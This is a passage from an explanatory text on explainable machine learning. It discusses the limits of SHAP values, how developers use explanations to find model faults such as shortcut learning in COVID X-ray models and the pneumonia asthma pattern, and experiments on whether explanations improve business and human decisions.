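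Their most quoted figure is that in 61.7% of these rules, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in at least one of the rule's 16 cases. Of all individual cases, about 10% had the problem, and in fewer than 0.2% an irrelevant feature had the largest value, as in the reminder example. Real models also don't resemble rules picked from a list of every possibility. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) discusses the objection that counterexamples should come from practical, complex models. The later paper *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such rules exist for any number of yes-or-no features, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs models with smoothly changing numerical outputs that have similar problems. These results show that having more features or smoother outputs doesn't rule out the problem,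 but they don't show how often it occurs in a trained credit model.

A better reference helps in some cases. If the analyst compares the applicant with someone who has the same setting but is missing one document, that document gets −1 and everything else gets 0, which is the explanation most people would want. But if the person missing the document has also opted out, the setting gets 0.5 and the document −0.5, even though neither person receives a reminder.

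The critics have also changed their position. *The Explanation Game* (2025), a later paper from the same line of work, attributes the problem to the rule that assigns a value to each set of features, rather than to Shapley values themselves. In SHAP, that value is an average output. An analyst could instead give a set the value 1 if fixing those features guarantees the result, and 0 if it does not. In the reminder example, each document then gets 1/3 and the opt-out setting gets 0. This works well for decisions but loses information about scores. In the loan model, short history would get 0 because the refusal doesn't depend on it, even though it adds 5 points to the applicant's risk.

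The drawback is computing time. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple types of model, which means no known method is fast in every case. A measure that always gives irrelevant features zero would have to solve this problem, so the same limit applies to it. A lender can still run an exact check for a small model or a few disputed decisions.

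How much the counterexamples count against SHAP depends on what its users expect from it. Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP divides a difference in outputs according to certain rules, and the counterexamples don't contradict that proof. But supporters of Shapley values have promised more. Marques-Silva and Huang quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote in 2010 that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. This is true if the feature has no influence on any case, but a customer will probably read it as a statement about only her own case, and then it can be false.

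### Whether a partial explanation can be true

Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation could replace the black box, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. This is a good argument against using a surrogate tree to explain how a black box treats every applicant, because the tree will misdescribe the model for some applicants, and they may be the ones who ask for an explanation.

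Other explanations describe only part of a model's behavior. "Without the high debt, this applicant's risk would have been 30% and the lender would have approved her" is true of the loan model, and one query can check it. It could not replace the model because it covers only this applicant. The rule that high debt and a recent late payment together always lead to refusal is also true, although it does not give the applicant's score. Both explanations are true but incomplete, so Rudin's argument does not rule out faithful explanations of black boxes.

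But a true explanation can still mislead, as the attribution of −4 does if the officer takes it as advice about borrowing. The reader cannot see what a partial explanation leaves out. General claims are also much harder to verify than claims about single cases. Anyone can check a rule against all eight types of applicant in the loan example, but 30 features produce far too many combinations to check, and for a complex model the analyst usually has to rely on a sample.

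Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that people cannot properly contest a decision through LIME or SHAP, because they would be challenging an approximation that has "no formal relationship" to the model. This overstates the problem, since exact Shapley values follow from the model's outputs by a fixed formula, and a checked counterfactual is a statement about two of those outputs. But neither lets an applicant point to the step in the calculation that she thinks is wrong, whereas with a scorecard she could dispute the number of points deducted for a late payment. Leonelli also thinks that language models have ended the choice between readable models and black boxes in many fields, since nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. A lender that scores applicants from an ordinary table of data still has that choice.

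## Using explanations to find and fix faults during development

A developer can work with a less faithful explanation than a refused applicant needs, because she can check it before acting on it. If a SHAP chart leads her to suspect that the model handles a feature wrongly, she can inspect the data and test the effect of changing the feature. She may lose some time if the suspicion is wrong, but could save weeks if it is right. Whether explanations speed up development therefore depends on how often they lead to real faults and how quickly developers would have found those faults without them.

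### The debugging loop

The developer starts with a global explanation, such as permutation importance. If a feature matters far more than expected, it may leak the outcome, as an earlier heart diagnosis did in the heart-attack screening data. If it matters far less, it may be broken, for instance because a software update changed its units. She then plots the effect of each important feature against its value and looks for sudden jumps. Caruana (2022) warns in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human, social or policy effects. A jump can also come from a code, such as a zero that means "not recorded".

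Next she looks at local explanations of the worst errors. Suppose she takes the 100 customers who repaid their loans despite having the highest estimated risks. In 40 of these cases, the recorded income is zero and income has the largest attribution. She also needs a comparison group, because a feature that dominates every explanation will also dominate the explanations of errors. Among 100 customers whom the model scored well, only three have a recorded income of zero, so the pattern is worth investigating.

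She then writes down a testable hypothesis that one branch entered zero when it had not asked about income, and that the model treats these customers as having none. If this is right, the original application forms should show ordinary incomes, and entering those incomes should lower the risk estimates. Writing these predictions down before checking them makes it harder to treat any result as confirmation. If the predictions hold, she marks the zeros as missing and retrains the model, changing nothing else.

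The final test should not depend on the explanation tool. Income will probably get smaller attributions in the new model, but this would also happen if the model now identified the same customers by their branch code. The developer needs to test the new model on cases that were not used to find the fault, such as cases from later months. At the same overall refusal rate, the new model should refuse fewer customers who went on to repay than the old one did. She can also blank out the income in some complete records and check that the risk estimates no longer jump.

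*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends similar controlled changes for AI used in surgery. It also advises collecting data in which a suspicious factor varies within every outcome group. For the lender, this would mean having data on both defaulters and repayers from every branch.

### What developers do in practice

Debugging was the main use of explanations in an early study of how organisations use them. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 30 people at some 20 organisations, most of them members of the non-profit Partnership on AI, about explanations they had put to use. Most of these explanations went to engineers checking their own models, and few reached customers. Feature attribution was the most common method, usually using Shapley values. The researchers also interviewed about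 20 data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not use explanation tools. Most struggled to work out why a model performed badly on certain inputs and hoped explanations would help.

One organisation in the study helps financial institutions explain their credit models. Before launch, risk analysts review the Shapley values to check that the model uses the features a person would. This can catch an absurd model, but it also favours explanations that match the analysts' intuition. They might reject a model for using a real but unfamiliar sign of default, or approve one that uses a familiar feature for a bad reason.

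Another organisation used heatmaps to debug a system that detects drivers' facial expressions. Its engineers found that a model meant to detect raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, since people who smile also raise their cheeks. They could check single videos this way, but not 100 million frames. Attributions can be averaged across a table because the income column means the same thing in every row, but the same pixel may show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next, so an average heatmap is meaningless.

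Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) and found that debugging was usually a group activity. The people who built a model relied on others, such as doctors, business analysts and auditors, to find its faults. Together they wrote test cases for which they knew how the model should behave. One consultant said that the top-ranked features were usually banal and the interesting ones started at about the fifth or sixth. Many interviewees had tried LIME and SHAP but were uneasy about them, mostly because the results were unstable and hard to understand. One said that LIME gave very different results on each run, while SHAP was consistent.

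Some of the slowest debugging happened after launch, when nobody knew whether the fault was in the model or in the software around it. One engineer said that a two-year historical run could take days to produce results. An explanation tool describes the model it is given, so it may show nothing wrong when the live system is sending that model the wrong data. A faster explanation also would not shorten the wait for the historical run.

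Both studies record what people did and thought, without checking whether the explanations led them to the right faults.

### How data scientists misread the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists could use standard tools to find faults. They first interviewed six data scientists about common problems, then built these problems into a task based on US census data from 1994. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, then answered questions about each problem. Five used SHAP on a LightGBM model, and six used a glass-box additive model. The researchers counted a problem as noticed if a participant expressed any confusion, suspicion or wish for more testing.

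| Problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded in two separate features | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 |
| Explanations of 20 errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

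On average, participants noticed about two and a half of the six problems. Noticing the last two depends more on general experience than on reading a chart. The first four are faults in the data, and participants noticed them on only 11 of 44 occasions, even though the questions directed them to the affected features. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant saw that an age of 38 had the largest positive effect on income and did not know why, but still concluded that it "makes sense".

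Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Half saw correct charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did and were not significantly more likely to mention a suspicion about the data or the model. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment.

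Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the score axis measured in a local explanation, and only 1.9% could do so for a global one. About half did not understand the axes at all, and many of these thought the scores were the model's predictions or the outcomes in the data. Participants read the glass-box model's charts more accurately and with less effort than the SHAP charts. Those with more machine learning experience tended to be more cautious about deployment.

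The study had no group without a tool, so it cannot show whether the charts helped or harmed. Survey participants also couldn't run their own checks, as a developer normally would. But the study is good evidence that installing a popular tool does not make developers competent to use it. A lender could plant a few faults in a copy of its data to see which ones its developers find and whether they need training before they rely on the charts.

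### X-ray models that learned the source of the picture

In 2020, several research groups reported models that accurately detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many of the groups got their X-rays of infected patients from one source and the rest from another. Any difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering on the images, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 using 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. The networks did well on held-out X-rays from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler models lost as much. The loss remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist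 had seen signs of COVID-19, so differing definitions of a positive case did not explain it.

The team then used saliency maps to look for the cause. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the letters marking the left or right side of the body, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the image. The researchers also trained networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders.

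To test the markers directly, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. A marker typical of positive X-rays raised the estimated odds of COVID-19, and one typical of negative X-rays lowered them. Swapping the markers changed the odds significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the models used the patient's position.

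This is a strong example of the debugging loop because the final evidence did not depend on the saliency maps. The poor results in Spain, not the maps, revealed that there was a fault, and DeGrave and colleagues already knew of an earlier study in which models had detected pneumonia from text on X-rays. The maps helped narrow down where to look.

Explanations may be more useful for finding shortcuts that work in both datasets, since an outside test would miss those. For example, the networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both. If more men than women tested positive everywhere, a model could do well in a new hospital partly by recognising men. The study was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, warned that such shortcuts could cause diagnostic errors in clinical use.

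Developers can also look for shortcuts without an explanation tool. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each look for one kind of cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detector can tell positive X-rays from negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found that positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, a public collection, differed in both sharpness and contrast. Similarly, a lender could train a model on the branch code alone and see whether its AUROC is well above 0.5. These tests only find shortcuts that someone has thought to look for.

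### The asthma pattern

A pneumonia model's rating of patients with asthma as low-risk is probably the best-known fault found by reading a model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the full history. In the mid-1990s, a large US project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but on another dataset they led by only about 0.02.

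The project had also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk of death. Patients with asthma had a low risk because they received intensive care, so using the rule to send them home would have been dangerous. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant patients, for instance, might also have done well because of extra care. The project chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but was easy to correct.

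Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with pairs of features, of the same type as the EBM, to 14,199 of these patients. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for the better of two black boxes and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern reappeared, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. In the additive model, an expert can set asthma's contribution to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. With a black box, removing the asthma column and retraining may not be enough, because wheezing or chronic lung disease could still partly identify the same patients.

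The neural networks had probably learned the chest-pain pattern as well, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Nobody noticed in the 1990s because the rule-based model had no rule about chest pain. A lender that trains a glass box alongside its black box has the same problem, since the glass box can reveal only the patterns it has learned itself.

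More test data would not have exposed the fault, because any hospital that treats asthma patients intensively will produce the same pattern, and a model gains accuracy by learning it. Caruana points out that the uncorrected model suits a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. Finding the fault took medical knowledge and a clear idea of what the model was for.

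Lending data can contain similar patterns. Customers with earlier arrears may default less often because staff phoned them every month. If the lender then used a model trained on this data to decide whom to phone, it would stop calling the people the calls had helped.

A post-hoc method such as partial dependence might have revealed the asthma pattern in the neural networks, but nobody found it that way.

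### Faults nobody suspects

Developers can usually test directly for a fault they already suspect, so explanations would be most valuable for faults they do not suspect. Julius Adebayo, who led the weight-scrambling tests, later studied this problem with Muelly and other colleagues in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. For some networks, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a slight blur in the background) to every training picture of one class.

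The researchers then checked that the networks had learned these cues. They added a cue to pictures that a network had placed in other classes and counted how many the network then moved to the class linked with the cue. They called a network faulty if it moved more than 85% of the pictures, and sound if it moved fewer than 10% for every cue and class.

The heatmaps highlighted the tag and the stripes when those were in the picture and a faulty network relied on them, but they were much less reliable for the blur. They also highlighted the tag for sound networks that ignored it. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score on which identical pictures get 1. On the dog photographs, plain gradients scored 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the sound one, so these maps would have given a developer no good reason to reject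 the faulty network rather than the sound one.

In a separate experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
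|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of chosen concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked without a warning. The ratings are slightly more encouraging, because heatmaps and concepts both lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. But 3 is a neutral rating, and a firm in a hurry might well launch a model that its reviewers feel neutral about. The only group that rejected the faulty model had both a warning and the concept method. That method measures how much a network depends on concepts the user has defined, so a user has to suspect hospital tags before she can test for them.

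Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain information about unknown faults, but often in a form people cannot see. For each of three artificial cues, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to recognise faulty networks from their explanations, using 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the other 30 of each, where guessing would be right half the time. When the cue was a small square in the corner, the classifier was right 80% of the time with heatmaps and 89% with influential training pictures, and it did well even on pictures without the square.

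This is a good reason to develop better tools, but it doesn't help much with the existing ones. A lender has one model to check and no collection of 140 similar models with known faults to compare it with.

Newer tools try to generate suspicions about faults automatically. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes one that looks for sounds that recur in the explanations of an audio model. It clearly identified three of the four shortcuts the models had learned. For the fourth, it reported a continuous sound when the actual cue was wind. It gave no false alarms for models without shortcuts. These results are better than those Adebayo and colleagues found for heatmaps, but they come from only a handful of planted cues.

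For text, *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model read training examples without their labels and propose superficial patterns that the classifier might be using. Each proposal comes with a short program that checks whether a text contains the pattern. Another language model then edits texts to test whether the classifier depends on the pattern. A developer no longer has to think of every possible fault herself, but still has to judge which patterns are harmful.

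### Whether explanations save time

Researchers have seldom measured how much development time explanations save. None of the studies above timed developers repairing a model with and without an explanation tool. The few timings published in 2025 cover smaller tasks.

In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), people without expertise judged whether a model's predictions were right. Those who saw a new type of example-based explanation took 12.9 seconds per case, compared with 15.7 for those who saw a standard type. Because both groups had explanations, the 18% difference does not show how much time explanations save compared with having none. Developers most need explanations when the model is wrong, but participants found both types less helpful in those cases.

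*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) included a control group. Participants answered questions about the behaviour of an AI agent that had learned by trial and error. They took 3.55 minutes per scenario with the new explanations and 3.68 minutes without them, a difference of about eight seconds that was not statistically significant.

There is more evidence that explanations help people notice faults in such agents. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, cite an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to play a video game without being able to see its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw explanations. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people who could query an agent's behaviour were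 better at finding its faults than people who watched a video summary, and more willing to give up a wrong hypothesis.

Other evaluations are too small to support firm conclusions. *HiBug2* (2025), a tool that groups an image model's errors by what the pictures have in common, reports ratings from four practitioners. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) used six sessions in which computer science students marked the concepts a model should not rely on.

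Rachum and colleagues propose a more direct test. They would give an AI coding agent a deliberately broken program and an explanation tool, let it use the tool freely within a fixed budget, and then measure how well the repaired program worked. A control without the tool would show whether the tool had helped. In August 2026 they had a design but no results, and they knew of no earlier benchmark of this kind.

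Some explanation tools may not help developers find faults. In AuditBench, a 2026 test in which AI agents look for hidden faults in other models, tools that scored well when tested alone often did not help the agent using them. Results from coding agents may not apply to people, but they would be useful to a firm whose agents do much of the debugging.

A lender could run its own small trial by planting ten faults in copies of a model, giving the explanation tool to half of its developers at random, and recording the hours each developer takes, including time spent on false alarms, until a fresh test confirms the repair. If the tool saved five hours on each of four faults, it would save 20 hours. But if reading the charts took an hour for each of the ten faults, and two false alarms took four hours each, the net saving would be two hours.

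## Using explanations in business decisions

Outside the development team, firms mainly use explanations to choose what to change in a process, to help an employee act on a single prediction, and to persuade people to use a model. A bank, for example, might want to find out which step of its application process loses good customers, help a loan officer decide when to override a refusal, or get branch staff to look at the model's scores. A tool can do well at one of these jobs and badly at another, so each use needs separate evidence that the tool works.

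A firm that changes a process because of an explanation needs to compare results with and without the change, because the explanation describes only the model. To test whether explanations improve employees' decisions, the firm needs to compare employees who see a prediction with its explanation to employees who see the same prediction without one. If the second group sees no prediction, the firm will attribute the prediction's effect to the explanation. If the firm uses explanations to persuade staff to use a model, it has to measure results as well as use, since staff who use the model more may also follow it more often when it is wrong.

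### Choosing what to change in a process

The best-documented case comes from a Swiss semiconductor plant. Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, worked with Hitachi ABB Power Grids, whose transistor chips go through 200 production steps. Some chips fail the final test, and engineers often can't tell which step damaged them. For each of 1,197 production batches, the team had the yield (the share of chips that passed) and 3,614 measurements, such as gas pressures and particle counts. To keep the real yields confidential, the company converted them to a 0–100 scale, on which the average batch scored 82.1.

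The team trained boosted trees to predict the yield and calculated a SHAP value for every measurement in every batch. It then combined these values into a score for each production step:

importance of a step = Σ over its measurements of (average size of the SHAP value, ignoring its sign)

A step that implants impurities in the silicon scored 4.18 and an etching step scored 2.30, while 159 of the 200 steps scored below 0.1. Engineers could not set the measurements in these two steps directly, but they could choose which machine to use. The team therefore averaged each step's SHAP values over the batches each machine had processed. One of the three implantation machines and one of the four etching machines had positive averages. Four of the other five had averages below −11.

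The plant tested both choices on a new batch of 24 wafers, the silicon discs from which it cuts the chips. It divided them into four groups of six and treated them identically in every other step. The rescaled yields were:

| | Worst etching machine | Best etching machine |
|---|---|---|
| Worst implantation machine | 38.2 | 85.7 |
| Best implantation machine | 50.6 | 86.0 |

In the plant studied by Senoner and colleagues, changing the etching and implantation machines raised the yield by 47.8 points. Nearly all of the gain came from the etching machine, although SHAP had ranked the implantation step higher. Senoner and colleagues explain that the plant had used the bad implantation machines more often, so that step accounted for more of the variation across past batches. A high importance score can therefore help a company find a step worth changing, but it doesn't show how much the change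 will improve the yield.

The experiment is good evidence that the etching machines differ, especially as the plant's experts suggested that the loading mechanism on one type of machine scratches the wafers. The size of the benefit is less certain. The control group used the worst machine at both steps, whereas normal production used a mixture. The study's headline result, a 21.7% reduction in yield loss, instead compares the best group with the average past batch (86.0 against 82.1 on the rescaled measure). The 3.9-point difference is based on one batch, and past batches had a standard deviation of 12.3, so luck could account for much of it.

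Hitachi ABB then used the method on another chip and changed two etching steps, after which yield loss fell by 51.3%. This figure compares February to June 2020 with July and August, without a control group. The company had chosen that chip because of its low yield, and unusually poor results often improve somewhat on their own. But the method did at least identify two steps that the company's usual tools, correlation analysis and expert knowledge, had missed.

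Simpler models also did worse on the first chip. A lasso, a linear model that drops features of little use, kept one measurement from the implantation step and missed the etching step. A single decision tree did not identify the worst etching machine as a problem. These results favour boosted trees with SHAP over two readable alternatives. A plant should also list the average yield for each machine at each step, which requires no model and might reveal the same fault.

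The method cannot find a cause that never varied. If an oven has always run at the wrong temperature, the records contain no batches made at the right temperature for a model to learn from. Manufacturing data can also be a poor fit for standard SHAP. *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis* (2025) points out that the calculation includes combinations of measurements from production routes that no wafer could follow, and that the default reference input ignores how plants group wafers into lots.

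A second semiconductor case has weaker evidence. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), which describes IBM's explanation toolkit, reports on a manufacturer whose engineers wanted a small decision tree they could read. IBM used an accurate neural network to help train the tree, which improved the tree's performance by about 13%. The tree's top features included certain pressures and acid concentrations. The engineers controlled some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. The account mentions no control group, so other changes at the plant may have contributed. The engineers also acted on the tree itself, so the case supports using a black box to build a readable model more than it supports explaining the black box.

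### Why an attribution is not a cause

The most common mistake people make when acting on an explanation is to assume that a feature's attribution shows what would happen if they changed that feature in the real world. Suppose a broadband company has a model that predicts which customers will leave, and support calls get large attributions. A manager concludes that calls cause customers to leave and makes the phone number harder to find. The table shows how this could go wrong with 1,000 customers, 200 of whom have a faulty connection.

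| Customers | Number | Share who leave | Number who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty connection, called support | 160 | 50% | 80 |
| Faulty connection, did not call | 40 | 75% | 30 |
| Good connection, called support | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| Good connection, did not call | 720 | 10% | 72 |

The model has no data on faults. It correctly predicts that 37% of callers (88 of 240) and 13% of other customers (102 of 760) will leave. A faithful explanation that uses a non-caller as the reference attributes 23 percentage points of a caller's risk to the call. The manager therefore expects that if nobody called, 13% of all customers would leave, or 134 instead of the current 190.

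Calls help the company keep customers, because support staff repair some of the faults. If nobody could call, and customers with faulty connections left at the same rate as those who don't call now, 150 of the 200 would leave, along with 80 of the other customers. The company would lose 230 customers, 40 more than it does now.

Neither the model nor the explanation is wrong here. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a model can be reliable, meaning that its predictions match the outcomes, and an explanation can be faithful to the model, without either reflecting how the outcomes come about. They write about scientists who use explanations to learn about nature, but the argument applies equally to a firm that wants to learn about its customers. Perfecting both the model and the explanation would therefore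 not solve the problem. More data on calls would make the broadband company's 37% and 13% more precise, but would not reveal the faulty connections.

Oh and Jin accept that a reliable model is enough for prediction, so the company can still use its model to forecast how many customers will leave. They also accept that a faithful explanation can suggest how something might work. But that suggestion only becomes a serious candidate with support from outside the model, such as established theory, evidence from similar systems that people already understand, or an experiment. So the explanation gives the company a reason to find out why people call.

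Adding data on connection faults to the model would solve the problem in this example. But the company would first have to realise that faults matter, and an attribution cannot show this because it covers only the features in the data.

A controlled trial can show whether the proposed change works. Suppose the company listens to some calls, suspects faulty connections, and decides to test a free line check. It offers the check to 5,000 customers picked at random and makes no offer to another 5,000. If 17% of the first group and 19% of the second leave, the offer has reduced customer losses by two percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points. The comparison has to include everyone who was offered the check, even those who declined it, because customers who accept may be more loyal to begin with.

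This trial would show whether the line check works, but not whether the explanation tool led to a better change than experienced staff would have proposed without it. To test that, the company could add a third group that receives the staff's change. If both changes work equally well, the tool has added nothing in this case.

### Helping an employee act on one prediction

A useful explanation would lead a loan officer to follow the model more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. An explanation that only makes her trust the model more will prevent some errors and cause others.

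Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested AI explanations with people doing their normal kind of work. At a Siemens factory, 48 workers inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. In an online experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed lesions. All participants saw a score from an AI system, and some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap marking the suspicious areas. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages a person's accuracy on problem cases and on normal cases.

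| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

These results are some of the best evidence in favour of explanations. People with and without the heatmap saw the same scores, so the heatmap accounts for the difference between the groups, and it did not slow people down. The factory workers got better at both following correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones. The radiologists only became more inclined to agree with the AI. They raised fewer false alarms but found no more lesions, and they overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes.

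The figures for wrong predictions are uncertain because, judging by its accuracy, the AI misclassified only five circuit boards and five X-rays. One or two heatmaps that happened to be clear or confusing on these images could have changed the result considerably.

On its own, the factory's AI had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% and found 92.9% of the defects, almost the same as workers with heatmaps. Heatmaps would therefore add very little in a factory that could let the AI decide, though they would help a lot where a person has to stay in charge.

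Most other experiments are less favourable. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school entrance test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that each could correct some of the other's errors. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation.

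On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Highlighting the words that LIME ranked as most important resulted in 88% accuracy. No explanation, even one written by a person, significantly improved on confidence alone in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

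Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people reasons for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Doubting a recommendation helps only if the person can find the right answer without the AI.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

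The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

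Averages over so many different tasks could hide situations where explanations help. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) examined whether participants in the same collection of studies were told the correct answer after each case, which happened in only 10 of the 74 studies. When people had explanations but not this feedback, the combination did worse than the better of human and AI alone, by 0.31 standard deviations (95% range −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30 standard deviations, though the range of −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero.

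Feedback could plausibly help people use explanations, because someone who sees the outcomes can learn what the explanations of wrong predictions tend to look like. But only 24 of the 370 results involved both explanations and feedback, and none of the studies randomly assigned which participants received feedback. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, participants who judged reviews learned the right answer immediately each time, and explanations still did not help them.

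In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a language model wrote arguments of varying persuasiveness for an AI's predictions. The arguments made people rely on the predictions more but did not improve their decisions on average. Reliance on inaccurate predictions rose at least as much as reliance on accurate ones, and persuasive arguments slowed people's decisions.

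### What separates the successes from the failures

The factory heatmaps probably worked because workers could check them. A heatmap marked a spot on the circuit board, and the worker could compare that spot with a picture of a faultless board without knowing how the AI worked or whether the heatmap was faithful. Highlighted words in a review are harder to check because a reader still has to weigh them against the rest of the text.

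A loan officer can easily check "the recorded income is zero" against the application form, but not "the late payment added 25 points", because nothing in the file shows whether 25 is the right number. A lender could therefore get more from a tool that directs officers to doubtful entries than from one that lists how much each factor contributed to the score.

The employee also needs information that is not in the model's data. For example, a loan officer who has spoken to an applicant may know that the applicant has just changed jobs. If the officer sees only the data the model used, and is less accurate than the model, intervening will probably make decisions worse, with or without an explanation.

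Feedback is hard to arrange in lending. A default may take a year or more to appear, and the lender never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Loan officers could instead practise on old loans with known outcomes and see the result after each decision.

Even an explanation that makes people agree more indiscriminately can improve accuracy if the model is usually right. For yes-or-no decisions:

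change in accuracy = a × (rise in following right predictions) − (1 − a) × (rise in following wrong predictions)

The AI was right on 90% of the X-rays. Heatmaps raised the radiologists' agreement with the AI by 9.7 percentage points when it was right and by 6.9 when it was wrong. The net change is 0.9 × 9.7 − 0.1 × 6.9, or about 8 more correct answers per 100 X-rays. But if following a wrong prediction is more than about 13 times as harmful as overruling a right one, the heatmaps do more harm than good. A lender can make the same calculation with the loss from a bad loan and the profit from a good one.

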